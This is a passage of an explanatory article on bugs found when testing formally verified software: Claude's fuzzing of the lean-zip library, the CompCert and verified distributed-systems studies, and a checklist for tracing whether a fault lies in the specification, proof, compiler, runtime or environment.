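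Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours on six parts of the library, including decompression, compression and the reading of ZIP and tar archives. It also wrote 48 malicious files based on known attacks on zlib, and used tools that detect invalid memory access and undefined behaviour. The fuzzers ran the code 105,823,818 times and found no memory faults in lean-zip's own code, but the testing exposed two bugs in code that the proofs didn't cover.

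One was a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24 bytes, calculating the sum in 64-bit arithmetic. If n was 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum was too large for 64 bits and wrapped around to 23, so the runtime reserved 23 bytes but allowed a file read of up to n bytes into them. A 156-byte ZIP file could trigger the overflow if the size of its compressed data was recorded as 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes. When Gopinathan published the post, the bug affected every version of Lean 4 and a fix was awaiting approval.

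The other bug was in lean-zip's archive parser, which no theorem covered. The parser read the size stated in a ZIP file and requested that much memory without checking it against the file's actual size. A tiny file with a stated size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. An attacker could use such a file for denial of service, making the program unavailable to its users. The standard `unzip` program checks the size first.

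The absence of memory faults is a good result for a compression library. *Pentest Report*, 7ASecurity's audit of the original zlib, lists a buffer overflow in the C code. But lean-zip's theorems probably explain only part of the result, because Lean's type system prevents most memory faults in any ordinary Lean program, and the archive parser had none of its own either. The tools looked mainly for crashes and invalid memory access, so the test provides less evidence about whether the library ever returns wrong data.

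### Earlier tests of verified software

Yang, Chen and colleagues had found a similar pattern in CompCert, which they described in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). They generated random C programs, compiled each with several compilers and compared the results. If one compiler's program gave a different answer from the others, that compiler was probably wrong. They reported more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers over three years.

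"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" reports six bugs in CompCert that silently produced wrong code, all in the unverified front end. One affected the expression `-1 <= (1 && x)`. The right-hand side is always 0 or 1, so the comparison is true, but the code CompCert generated returned 0, meaning false. CompCert's main developer later extended the verified part to cover the conversions between number types involved in these bugs.

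Two more bugs came from CompCert's formal model of the PowerPC processor. The model omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction, so CompCert could produce an instruction that doesn't exist. The assembler rejected it, so no faulty program resulted. The researchers also found a few inputs that crashed CompCert. But after about six years of processor time, they had found none of the errors in optimisation steps that they had found in every other compiler they tested.

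Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research prototypes that keep data consistent across several servers: IronFleet, verified in Dafny, and Verdi and Chapar, verified in Rocq. They found 16 bugs.

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi assumed that one network read returns a whole request, and failed when it returned only part |
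| specification | 2 | IronFleet's allowed a server to carry out a duplicated request twice |
| verification tools | 3 | if the solver crashed, IronFleet's build tool reported that any program was correct |

IronFleet's server handled duplicates correctly, but its specification didn't require this. To show the gap, the researchers disabled duplicate handling by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. The developers confirmed the gap but didn't consider it a bug, because they had a different understanding of the property they had proved.

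In more than eight months, Fonseca and colleagues found no mistakes in the verified protocols, the rules by which the servers reach agreement. Reports on four widely used unverified systems listed 12 protocol bugs in one year, with at least one in each system. The researchers warn against comparing total bug counts, since the unverified systems were much larger and had far more users.

One of Verdi's crashes did occur in code generated from a verified function. The function built a list of the requests that a slow server had missed, using recursion much as `total` does. When a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the function exhausted the stack. The proof was valid, but it didn't cover stack memory. Proofs can cover limits of this kind, and IronFleet's developers had proved that every network message would fit into a single packet.

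### Whether such bugs count against verification

Neither of the bugs in Gopinathan's post contradicts a theorem, although the post's title suggests that Lean proved something false. Defenders of verification can therefore reply that both bugs were in places where nobody had proved anything. The earlier studies support this reply, because thorough searches of the verified parts found almost nothing. The reason, according to Fonseca and colleagues, is that a mistake in verified code survives only if the specification or the verifier also contains a mistake that hides it.

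This reply doesn't help a user whose computer an attacker has taken over through the runtime. People run whole programs, and an announcement that a library is "verified" rarely mentions its archive parser. The reply can also excuse any bug if developers decide only afterwards what the proof was meant to cover. It is more convincing for CompCert, whose developers and users have described the limits of its proof in detail, so a bug inside those limits would count against the proof. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) is entirely about where errors could still cause wrong code.

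Jones (2017) raises a different objection in a post to a system safety mailing list, *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. He argues that a fair comparison would set formal verification against other methods at the same cost, to see which produces the most reliable software. None of these studies makes that comparison, and cheaper AI-written proofs could change the result.

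The studies give developers good reason to test the unproved parts of a verified program most heavily. Fonseca and colleagues built tests for the boundary between verified and unverified code, and these detected 13 of the 16 bugs in their study.

### Locating a bug

A failure can have more than one cause. The malicious ZIP file reached the overflow in Lean's runtime only because the archive parser had not checked the stated size. These questions help to trace each cause:

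1. Does the source code itself call for the wrong behaviour? If not, skip to question 4.
2. Does a theorem rule out that behaviour for the input in question? If not, the fault is in the **specification**, which is too weak or doesn't cover that part of the program. The missing size check in lean-zip is an example.
3. If a theorem does rule it out, does the proof have an unfinished step or an added axiom, rely on a bug in the checker, or describe a model that differs from the real code? Then the fault is in the **proof** or in how someone connected it to the program.
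4. Does the failure disappear with a different compiler, or without replacement functions such as `wrongTotal`? Then the fault is in the **compiler** or in what it was told to substitute.
5. Does a small, unrelated program fail in the same way when it makes the same library call? Then the fault is in the **runtime**. Gopinathan reproduced Lean's buffer overflow in five lines.
6. Does the failure depend on the available memory, the timing, the disk or the network? Then the fault is in the **environment** or in an assumption about it. Verdi's stack overflow belongs here.
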